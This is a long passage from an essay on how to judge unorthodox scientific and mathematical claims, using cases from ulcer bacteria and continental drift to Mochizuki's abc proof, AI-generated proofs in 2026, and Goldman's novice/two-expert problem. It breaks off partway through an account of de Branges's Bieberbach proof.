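Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began with a correlation. They examined 100 patients and found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. In 1983 an Australian society of gastroenterologists accepted 59 of the 67 reports submitted for its meeting and turned Marshall's down. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that the microbiologist Martin Blaser heard Marshall speak that year and thought he was a madman. Blaser later became a leading researcher on the bacterium.

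In *The first 5 years of Helicobacter pylori research*, McNulty (2023) describes how other researchers soon tested the two men's work, contrary to the usual story that the profession ignored them for a decade. She writes from inside one of the first British laboratories to study the bacterium. Marshall sent freeze-dried cultures to Worcester in 1983, and researchers there soon grew the bacterium from local patients. Their series of 80 patients, published in May 1984, confirmed the link with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. A conference on related bacteria in July 1985 had 28 reports on the new organism, 16 of them from Britain.

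Microbiologists accepted almost at once that the bacterium existed. Gastroenterologists took longer to accept that it caused ulcers, partly because they already had an explanation that worked. Drugs that reduced stomach acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. McNulty also mentions less admirable reasons, including that private practices depended on patients whose ulcers kept coming back and that the makers of acid-reducing drugs funded research.

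Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium. He developed gastritis but no ulcer, and most infected people never get one, so the experiment did not prove his main claim that the bacterium causes ulcers. A stronger test was whether killing the bacteria would prevent relapse, because the main weakness of the standard treatment was that ulcers usually returned when it stopped. In a trial that Marshall's group ran in 1985 and 1986, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who had lost it.

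Critics objected that the bismuth in the treatment might protect the stomach lining in some other way, so Austrian researchers left it out. According to Thagard, ulcers returned in 85% of the patients who took only an acid reducer and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. Trials took up much of the eleven-year delay, because each had to follow patients for a year or more to see who relapsed. One researcher, David Forman, set out to demolish what he called a "totally crazy hypothesis" but ended up supporting Marshall.

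### Continental drift waits for a test

Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His evidence was coastlines that fit together, similar fossils and rocks on distant continents, and signs that places once had very different climates. Most American geologists rejected the theory in the 1920s. One eminent critic, William Berryman Scott, called it "utter, damned rot", according to Discover's *Continental Drift*.

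One good objection was that the forces Wegener suggested, the earth's rotation and the pull of the sun and moon, are far too weak to push the continents through the rock beneath them. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, he knew this and wrote that drift theory still awaited its Newton. In the modern theory, the continents ride on moving plates instead of ploughing through rock.

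But the historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that the lack of a mechanism doesn't explain why geologists rejected drift. They debated several mechanisms, including Arthur Holmes's proposal that slow currents of hot rock drag the continents along, which is close to today's accepted explanation. She attributes the rejection to earlier commitments. American geologists disliked theories that came before the evidence, and drift conflicted with a model of the earth's crust that had predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely. It was reasonable to doubt drift because of that conflict, although the model eventually had to change.

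Wegener's evidence was also weak because his opponents could explain it too. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but if the bridges had existed, the fossils would have been about as likely without drift as with it. Surveyors of the time couldn't detect drift directly either, because the plates move only a few centimetres a year.

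Geophysicists gained a better test in the 1960s, after learning that the earth's magnetic field reverses. Lawrence Morley in Canada and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain realized that if new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock should record the reversals as parallel magnetic stripes. The US Navy had paid for large magnetic surveys of the sea floor for its own purposes, so the people who collected the data had no stake in the debate over continental drift. By 1966 scientists had found the predicted stripes, which a geologist could see on a map without any opinion about what moves the continents. Nobody could have run this test in 1926, when it was fair to say that Wegener had not proved his case but unfair to call it "rot".

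### Semmelweis had the figures

Ignaz Semmelweis had much better evidence in 1847 than Wegener had. The Vienna Maternity Hospital admitted women to two clinics on alternate days, so the patients in each were alike. From 1840 to 1846, 98.4 mothers died per 1,000 births in the medical students' clinic, compared with 36.2 in the clinic for student midwives. The medical students came to the ward straight from dissecting corpses. Semmelweis had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 the rate was 12.7 in their clinic and 13.3 in the midwives' clinic.

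A doctor did not need to believe in his "decomposing animal organic matter" to see that the gap had closed. The hospital's older records pointed the same way. The medical historian Irvine Loudon reprints them in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*:

| Period | Practice | Deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1784–1822 | No routine post-mortems | 12.5 |
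| 1823–1832 | Routine post-mortems | 53.0 |
| 1833–1838 | Two clinics, each with both kinds of student | 66.6 and 55.8 |
| 1839–1847 | Medical students in one, midwives in the other | 90.2 and 33.8 |
| 1848–1859 | Medical students wash in chlorine | 35.7 and 30.6 |

Routine antisepsis reached maternity wards only in the 1880s, and it came from the surgeon Joseph Lister, who had not heard of Semmelweis when he developed it. Loudon blames much of the slow adoption on Semmelweis, who waited thirteen years to publish and then produced a muddled, combative book. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls this explanation a myth that has tarnished his reputation. Semmelweis did publish late, but that can't fully explain the slow adoption. According to The New York Review of Books, his colleague Ferdinand von Hebra published accounts of the work in December 1847 and April 1848 and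 invited other doctors to try the method.

The figures also gave a sceptic some grounds for doubt. Between the early 1840s and 1848 the midwives' death rate fell by almost two thirds, although the new hand-washing rule was for the medical students. Something else must have been saving lives that year, so hand-washing can't explain the whole fall in the students' clinic. The difference between the two clinics' death rates is sounder evidence. It shrank from about 56 deaths per 1,000 births in 1839–1847 to about 5 in 1848–1859.

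That small difference also casts doubt on the story that Vienna simply went back to its old ways. Carl Braun, who became professor of obstetrics there in 1856, shows that a judge can act on a result while still rejecting the theory that predicted it. He opposed Semmelweis's theory throughout his career, but he seems to have kept some of the practices, as *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as assistant* points out. For example, he told students not to examine women while their hands still smelled of corpses.

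### What separated the discoveries from the mistakes

| Claim | Early evidence | What settled it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Coastlines, fossils, rocks | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor | 1915–1966 |
| Hand-washing | Death rates in two clinics | Germ theory and Lister's antisepsis | 1847–1880s |
| Quasicrystals | Electron diffraction | X-ray diffraction of larger crystals | 1984–1987 |
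| Ulcer bacterium | Bacterium in all 13 duodenal ulcer patients | Fewer relapses after antibiotics | 1983–1994 |
| Polywater | Odd properties, then a spectrum | Chemical analysis, comparison with sweat | 1966–1971 |
| Cold fusion | Reports of extra heat | Repeats with better measurements | March–November 1989 |
| LK-99 | Resistance drop, partial levitation | Copper sulfide tests, pure crystals | July–August 2023 |

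Experts thought all seven claims implausible, so their doubts don't separate the breakthroughs from the errors. Credentials would have misled a judge. Deryagin, Lippincott and Fleischmann were established authorities on the methods they used, whereas Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology and Marshall was still in training. Manner was no better a guide, since Semmelweis raged at his critics and a former sceptic told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

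Having a mechanism didn't distinguish the breakthroughs from the mistakes either. Semmelweis could not say what the matter on the students' hands was, and Shechtman's first model was wrong. Polywater came with a diagram of its molecules, and early calculations for LK-99 suggested electronic features sometimes associated with superconductivity. Successful replication alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart, since other laboratories reproduced polywater for years.

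The clearest difference was that only the real discoveries held up under better tests. Larger quasicrystals gave sharper diffraction patterns, and antibiotics still helped patients when bismuth was removed from the treatment. Polywater turned out to be contaminated however carefully chemists cleaned it, and pure LK-99 was an insulator. Critics of polywater and LK-99 could also reproduce the strange effects with ordinary materials, such as sweat or iron filings, but Shechtman's critics never reproduced his diffraction patterns with twinned crystals.

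A judge has to wait for that kind of evidence, but two other differences were visible early. One was whether the author had tested the most obvious ordinary explanation. Shechtman had ruled out twinning before submitting a paper. The LK-99 team reported copper sulfide in its own sample and apparently never checked how copper sulfide behaves at 104 °C. Jain told Garisto that he could hardly believe they had missed it.

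The other sign was whether something that should have accompanied the effect was missing. Polywater didn't convert the water around it, cold fusion produced no deadly neutrons, and LK-99 only partly floated. This sign is useful but can mislead. Most people who carry *Helicobacter* don't have ulcers, and a critic in 1984 could have called that a missing consequence too.

Seven famous cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio for any of these signs, and survivorship bias affects the choice of all four successes. For example, nobody would list Lykoudis without the later work of Marshall and Warren.

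### When judges disagree about whether a test worked

All of these checks depend on judges agreeing that the test was done properly. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that in a real dispute, judges may have no neutral way to decide this. His main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland. General relativity predicts gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, and Weber expected a passing wave to make a large aluminium bar ring very faintly. In 1969 he announced that his bars had detected them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

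Their results could mean that Weber was wrong, or that their detectors were not good enough. To find out whether a detector works, a physicist would want to check whether it picks up gravitational waves. But that requires knowing whether there are waves strong enough to pick up, which is what the detector was built to discover. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), he looks back on more than forty years of fieldwork that began with this dispute, and on his early argument that repeating the experiments could not by itself settle it.

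Physicists nevertheless stopped believing Weber by about 1975. According to a summary of Collins's work on Cardiff University's website, this happened because of how Weber's critics presented their results, which Collins considers ambiguous. Most critics had hedged until Richard Garwin stated flatly in print that Weber was wrong, and others became equally blunt. On this account, agreement among the scientists settled a question that the measurements alone could not have settled.

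The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists could escape the circle through calibration. They could give a bar detector a small electrical push of known energy and check whether it registered the push. A detector that picks up the known pushes but finds no waves is probably working, regardless of what its owner believes about gravity. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes this as a way to validate results independently of their interpretation.

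Collins answered that calibration assumes a gravitational wave would affect the bar as an electrical push does. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting that assumption. Logically, he could have, but he would then have needed to explain why energy from a wave should ring the bar when the same amount from a wire did not.

The critics also had evidence that Weber's analysis was finding coincidences that weren't there. He had reported that his detector and another group's had responded at the same moments, but confusion over time zones had led him to match recordings made four hours apart. Those recordings couldn't have captured the same wave. Nautilus judges the critics' results far more credible than Weber's, which seems right. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with instruments far more sensitive than his, and the signal was much too weak for his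 bars to have registered.

The regress is worst when nobody can test an instrument on something already understood. This was not a serious problem for most of the seven claims, since a physicist can check a resistance meter on a piece of copper wire and hospitals can count deaths. But Deryagin could still blame unfavorable results on the laboratories that got them. When others found impurities in their polywater, he replied in 1970 that he could not be responsible for bad results that were not his own, as if a contaminated sample showed only that its makers had failed to produce the real thing. He could no longer say this once his own group had found silicon in its samples.

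## Learning an unfamiliar framework in order to judge it

A chemist could settle the argument about polywater by analysing a sample, but a referee can't test a 300-page proof that way. Unless someone has verified the proof with a proof assistant (a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language), the referee has to spend months or years learning how the proof's new mathematical objects work.

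Instead of reading from beginning to end, a sensible judge first looks for something familiar, such as a known theorem that the new theory ought to reproduce. The judge can also ask the author for one consequence in familiar terms, such as a new fact about whole numbers. If these checks go well, the judge can attend seminars where the author has to answer questions. Rewriting the argument independently, if possible with other tools, takes the most work, but it usually exposes gaps that a reader would skim over, because the judge has to write out each step.

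### Hardy reads Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, containing about a hundred theorems and almost no proofs. In a 1936 lecture, Hardy used fifteen of the formulas to explain how he had judged the letter. He looked first for anything he recognized. One formula resembled results he had proved himself, and another was a classical formula of Laplace. Hardy was an expert on integrals, so he tried to prove two that were new to him and succeeded, though with more trouble than he had expected. The infinite series impressed him more. One was already known, but the others were harder than they looked, and he suspected that Ramanujan had more general theorems in reserve.

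Three formulas about continued fractions defeated him completely. One of them is:

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5)

The fraction on the left never ends. Anyone with a calculator can check that both sides are about 0.998136, but that doesn't explain why they are equal. Hardy had never seen anything like it, but he decided that these formulas must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false.

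Strangeness alone would have been poor evidence, since cranks invent strange formulas too. Hardy's conclusion was reasonable because the same letter contained difficult results that he had proved. Ramanujan's equations were also exact, and a numerical check of an invented equation of this kind would almost certainly show an error in the first few decimal places.

A single spot check could have misled a judge, because parts of the letter were wrong. Ramanujan believed that rounding the result of one formula gave the exact answer, but the formula was only an approximation. A judge who tested only that formula might have dismissed the letter, but the mistake later led Hardy and Ramanujan to some of their best joint work.

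In 1912, M. J. M. Hill, a mathematician in London, saw that Ramanujan gave the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … the value −1/12, and wrongly concluded that Ramanujan did not understand sums that grow without limit. The value is absurd in the ordinary sense of "sum", but it is the value at −1 of Riemann's zeta function, which extends the sum to cases where ordinary addition fails. Ramanujan was using "sum" in a new sense, as Copernicus did with "planet", and a reader who knew the zeta function could translate his statement.

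Hardy's check justified further work, but he did not take it as proof of the rest, and he wrote back to ask for proofs. Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914. Mathematicians needed much longer to understand everything in his notebooks. Bruce Berndt began working through them systematically in the 1970s and published the results with proofs in five volumes between 1985 and 1998.

### Heegner's supposed gap

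Numerical agreement can also mislead. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but isn't one. It comes so close because 163 is the largest of nine numbers with an unusual property: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. Mathematicians can use the square root of the negative of any of these to extend the whole numbers to a larger system where everything still factors into primes in only one way. Lamé wrongly assumed that other number systems had this property in his attempted proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Gauss suspected that the list was complete, and by 1934 mathematicians knew that at most one number could be missing.

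In 1952 Kurt Heegner, who had worked as a radio engineer and schoolteacher, published a proof that the list of nine numbers was complete. He reduced the hard cases to the equation 2x(x³ + 1) = y². Its only whole-number solutions (x, y) are (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, ±2) and (2, ±6). These six solutions correspond to six of the nine numbers, and the other three are easy to handle.

The difficult part was the reduction, which used facts about special functions from an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber. Specialists believed that Heegner had relied on something Weber never proved, so they set the paper aside. The mathematician Bryan Birch later remarked that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate the achievement. Heegner's judges therefore lacked a framework that earlier mathematicians had known.

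Heegner died in 1965, shortly before Alan Baker and Harold Stark produced accepted proofs in 1966 and 1967. When Stark compared his proof with Heegner's, he found them closely related. Stark, Birch and Max Deuring worked through Heegner's paper and found that it was essentially right and that a supposed gap was easy to fill.

His readers had some excuse, because he was unknown and the paper was hard to follow. Checking the conclusion would not have helped them either, since everyone expected the answer to be nine and someone with a faulty proof would have aimed for the same number. But they treated a step that might be unproved as if someone had shown it to be false. The delay held up not only the theorem but also the paper's method for finding points on certain curves, which Birch later developed into a major tool of number theory.

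### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers setting out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he claims proves the abc conjecture. The papers total about 500 pages, compared with 27 for Heegner's, and depend on hundreds more pages of Mochizuki's earlier work.

The conjecture can be stated without his vocabulary. It concerns whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c, and the product of the different primes that divide them. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, much less than 128. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent. His work therefore had a consequence that other mathematicians could understand in their own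 terms, but they could not use it as a spot check because nobody knew whether it was true.

Seminars did not help much. Mochizuki would not travel abroad to lecture, but he answered questions by video at a workshop in Oxford in December 2015. Many participants followed the talks on background material but got lost when the speakers reached the new theory. Only a small group, mostly people who worked closely with Mochizuki, said they had understood and verified the whole proof.

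In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German experts in related areas, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They objected to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, an inequality that the proof of abc depends on. The theory uses many separate copies of the same number systems. At this step, Mochizuki compares a quantity in one copy with multiples of it in others, where the factors are the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on. Scholze and Stix argued that he must first state how the copies' scales correspond, and that doing this consistently brings the square factors back in, so the inequality no longer gives any useful information. Leaving the factors out would be like comparing a length in feet with a length in metres without converting. They concluded that no small change could rescue the strategy.

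Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory until it stopped working. In his view, the argument depends on keeping the copies separate, and Scholze and Stix had merged them. He pointed out that mathematicians often glue identical pieces together, as when they build a sphere from two copies of a plane by matching each nonzero point t in one with 1/t in the other. If they treat the two planes as the same plane, they no longer get a sphere.

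The example shows that a construction can depend on keeping copies separate, but it doesn't answer the objection. For the sphere, the rule that matches t with 1/t is explicit, and anyone can check what follows from it. Scholze and Stix wanted an equally explicit account of how the scales in Corollary 3.12 match, and didn't think Mochizuki had given one. Their objection seems stronger, though a reader who hasn't learned the theory can't rule out that they mistranslated it.

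The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki's own institute publishes, after a review that took more than seven years. He was the journal's chief editor but recused himself from the decision. After publication, most number theorists outside his circle still regarded the conjecture as open. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, has proposed a different version of the argument, which neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts.

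In 2025 Mochizuki expressed interest in translating the theory into Lean. This could help with the point in dispute, because Lean would require an explicit rule wherever the argument moves between copies. A complete formal proof would establish the inequality. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, since Mochizuki could say that the translators had misunderstood him.

### Reading the Unique Games proof

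Mochizuki could answer questions about his work, but the mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 had no human author for readers to question. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs.

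Some specialists recognized their own methods, as Hardy had looked for his. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, appeared in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, expected that checking and digesting those proofs would take months.

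The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of variables. Once one variable in a pair has a value, the condition allows exactly one value for the other. Khot conjectured that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can distinguish lists in which nearly all the conditions can hold at once from lists in which hardly any can. Many experts doubted this. The conjecture implies that a single technique, semidefinite programming, gives the best possible approximation for many problems, which seemed too good to be true (Quanta Magazine, 2018).

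Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, never shared the doubt. Aaronson (2026) published the messages she sent him on the night of the release in *The Mathocalypse*. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which write a value redundantly so that testing a few positions can expose an inconsistent answer. Moshkovitz knew the standard ones, the long code and the short code, and the paper's code was neither. She called it a "completely new bizarre code" with a "crazy recursive construction". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

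She then asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to restate the main construction in her field's terms. In her field, a test needs completeness, meaning that an honest encoding nearly always passes, and soundness, meaning that an encoding that often passes must be close to an honest one. Astra stated both properties for the new code by assembling claims scattered throughout the paper, which saved her a lot of searching. But the model and the proof came from the same company, so the translation helped her read the paper but was not an independent check.

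The Unique Games proof is less unfamiliar than it first appeared. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI readings to separate new ideas from old ones in 38 of the 372 problem families. The main new object in the Unique Games proof is a decoder that turns each point of a large space into a short message, together with a particular kind of random noise. The noise rarely changes the message, but any sufficiently rich set of linear measurements has a good chance of detecting it. In 2018, other researchers tried to get a similar effect from more complicated tests but could not fit them together. OpenAI's proof keeps a simpler test and changes the noise, so an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra applies without modification. Much of the rest also uses known methods, so a specialist has far less to learn than a reader of Mochizuki does.

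Moshkovitz complained that the paper used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. Xie's survey suggests a way for a specialist to check one such worry without following the new code. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer had already found a method that solves unique games faster than exhaustive search. If the proof converted ordinary hard problems into unique games of modest size, their method would solve those problems faster than most experts believe possible. The games in OpenAI's construction are too large for this to happen, although the paper doesn't discuss it.

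Lean has checked the proof of the full statement, so specialists can accept that the conjecture is true and read the proof to find out why. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

### The Hodge proof

No such certificate exists for OpenAI's proof of the rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. For a shape defined by polynomial equations, the Hodge conjecture predicts which topological features come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. An abelian variety is a doughnut-like shape, possibly with many dimensions, whose points can be added together. CM abelian varieties have as many extra symmetries as possible.

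By September 2026, human specialists had made partial progress that a reader can use to test the new proof. According to *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* (2026), Eyal Markman had proved the conjecture for every abelian variety of dimension four. *A holomorphic (2, 2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026) describes what was still missing for CM abelian varieties in higher dimensions. An earlier theorem by Fumio Hazama shows that handling one type of feature, known as type (2,2), would be enough. A reader can therefore try to follow how OpenAI's argument produces the features of that type, and check whether it gives the right answer in dimension four. A wrong answer would expose an error, though passing this check would not prove the general theorem.

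Xie's survey classes the proof as a new combination of existing methods, so it may contain fewer new ideas than the Unique Games proof, but it is still hard to check. The result removes technical obstacles from the work of Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London, who was glad to see the problem solved. But according to the Russian news site Vek, he told the Financial Times in late November that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Kim can assume the theorem in his own papers, but they would then depend on an argument that nobody has vouched for.

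### Rewriting a proof

Volunteers have started to rewrite OpenAI's papers. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve write-ups that are hard to understand or leave out citations. A better write-up doesn't guarantee a correct proof, since an editor can make a paragraph clearer without noticing that it is wrong. Rewriting is a stronger check when it produces a simpler proof of the same result.

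Mathematicians who doubt the first proof of the Komlós conjecture can now check the theorem without learning that proof's framework. The conjecture states that, given vectors of length at most 1, one can add or subtract each of them so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed bound, however many vectors and dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, credited to an AI research agent called Odin, was technical and used heavy machinery. Afonso Bandeira then showed that much of the machinery was unnecessary for anyone who didn't need the best possible bound, and Karingula and Lovett later found an elementary proof.

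In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its length when written using a shared library of known concepts. On this view, a rewriter makes a proof easier to understand by spotting familiar patterns and replacing each with a name. Length is a useful but incomplete guide, because the library's definitions can hide the hard part.

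Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that finding the framework for one of his best theorems was the hard part, and that the proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The referee's 300-page manuscript similarly ends with a short answer. A good framework can make a hard question easy, but an author can also assume the answer in a definition by mistake, so the referee should check most carefully the definitions that the short proof uses.

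### What understanding adds

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that solving a problem involves five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and eventually putting the result into textbooks in its most natural form. AI has sped up the first two, and Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later ones. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

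Tao has a good case for using this test to judge what a proof contributes to its field, though it would be too strict as a test of truth. Mathematicians can apply a theorem they don't understand, but they need to know how the proof works to adapt its methods to other problems. Xie, for example, took a lemma from one of OpenAI's papers on circuits, the networks of simple operations that computers use, and extended the paper's result from circuits with three layers to circuits with any fixed number of them. As for truth, in November 2026 a mathematician used AI to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof is 17.4 million lines long. The proof is no less correct because nobody can lecture on it.

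Tao also warns that an easily readable proof can be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. AI-written proofs often contain pages of trivial steps and cover the new idea only briefly. A judge looking for where such a proof might fail lacks the clues that human authors tend to leave.

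### When the effort is worth making

Early checks matter because learning a framework takes so long. If it takes six months and 1 manuscript in 1,000 is sound, judges who studied them all would spend about 500 years of work for each sound one. If they studied only manuscripts with a sign that has a likelihood ratio of 18, they would spend about 28 years, and with two such independent signs about two. Hardy had several good signs after one evening. A judge should usually stop reading if the author can't offer any checkable consequence, or can't say which step achieves what earlier methods could not.

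The reader usually has to do the work of learning a new framework. Tao points out that referees work voluntarily and get little credit for it. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI spent between $100 and $1,000 on computing for each result, while a single specialist like Wilton faces months of reading. Prizes can help, but they influence what people look for. In 2023 the Japanese entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a paper that exposed a fundamental flaw in Mochizuki's theory. That prize offers nothing to a reader who studies the theory for a year and finds it sound. Authors could do more of the work themselves by supplying worked examples, precise references and, where possible, a formal proof.

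Someone who has spent years on a framework may no longer be impartial. They may have papers and students that depend on it, and would find it painful to admit that the time was wasted. Specialists are also self-selected. Suppose 20 people begin to study a theory, and 17 give up at a step they can't follow and say nothing in public. The three who accept the step carry on and endorse the theory. This could happen whether the theory was right or wrong, so a judge also needs to know how many people started and why the others stopped.

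Experts invested in something else can also be biased. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress on a conjecture because they believed it was true. An OpenAI model later disproved it. The people best prepared to read an AI proof have often spent years on the same problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes admiration mixed with more complicated feelings after OpenAI solved a problem he had worked on as a graduate student.

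Tao's lecture test is a partial remedy. A reader who has mastered a framework should be able to explain the critical step to specialists who have nothing invested in it, and those specialists should then be able to explain it to others without the reader's help. Heegner's argument passed this test once Birch, Deuring and Stark had worked through it. Mochizuki's supporters have had since 2012 to do the same for Corollary 3.12, but Scholze and Stix left Kyoto unconvinced after Mochizuki spent a week explaining it to them.

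## Judging by the arguments and records of rival experts

Most people who need a view on Mochizuki's proof will never spend a year learning his theory, and no proof assistant has checked it. A journalist or a funder can still compare him with Scholze and Stix. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem and asks whether people can have good reasons to trust one rival expert more than the other while remaining novices.

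The question goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is less pessimistic, arguing that novices who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

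### What a novice can observe

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way to check it and exoteric if a novice can. Most premises of a specialist's argument are esoteric, and a novice also struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion. But a novice can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. An expert who answers them all probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered. This is weak evidence, because an empty reply can look like a good one. For example, Mochizuki had a reply to the objection that Scholze and Stix raised in Kyoto, but a novice can't tell whether it works. Speed and fluency are even weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both.

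Credentials show that established experts once found a person competent in the field's methods and accepted facts, so credentials are only as reliable as the field. They also help little when both sides have them, and a person with an unorthodox claim may lack them because the field rejects the claim.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove distortion, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader has good reason to discount the companies' results. Knowing the experts' interests doesn't help a novice choose between them when both have something to gain, or when a whole discipline shares a bias and so does everyone the novice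 might consult.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A statement that novices can't assess when an expert makes it ("esoteric") can later become one they can check ("exoteric"). Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there will know on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right, when guesses would nearly always fail, must have some special knowledge and can then vouch for others. In practice, however, novices rarely have the records. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

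### Why counting experts can fail

Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much Y's agreement adds. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is:

(chance X accepts if the claim is true ÷ chance X accepts if it is false) × (chance Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance Y agrees with X if it is false)

If X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the first factor is 4. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, the second factor is also 4, for a total of 16. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second factor is 1 and the total stays at 4, no matter how many such followers X has. Y's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when X is right than when X is wrong. Even someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same in both cases.

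A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each independent expert judgment shifts the odds by a factor of four. If a leader with a hundred followers accepts the claim, and three equally good experts who judged separately reject it, the odds become 4 ÷ 64, or 16 to 1 against the claim.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. One reason for caution is that followers choose their leaders. If able students tend to leave bad teachers, a large following is some evidence that a teacher is good. So a novice should find out how each supporter came to agree. Most of the people who vouched for Mochizuki's proof had worked closely with him, so their number is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached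 their view separately.

Goldman says his conclusion is a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem, although it agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical question themselves.

### The record of Louis de Branges

In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. According to the conjecture, if a function z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice on the disc of complex numbers of size less than 1, then each coefficient aₙ has size at most n.

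De Branges's record counted against him. BookOfProofs' *Person* notes that in 1964 he had given an incorrect proof of another well-known conjecture, about invariant subspaces. When rumours of the new proof spread in March 1984, many mathematicians were sceptical, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Few had given the proof serious attention when he arranged to present it in Leningrad, as Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. He was already due to visit the Soviet Union on an academic exchange. By luck, Leningrad was also where I. M. Milin worked, and de Branges had proved Milin's own stronger conjecture as well.

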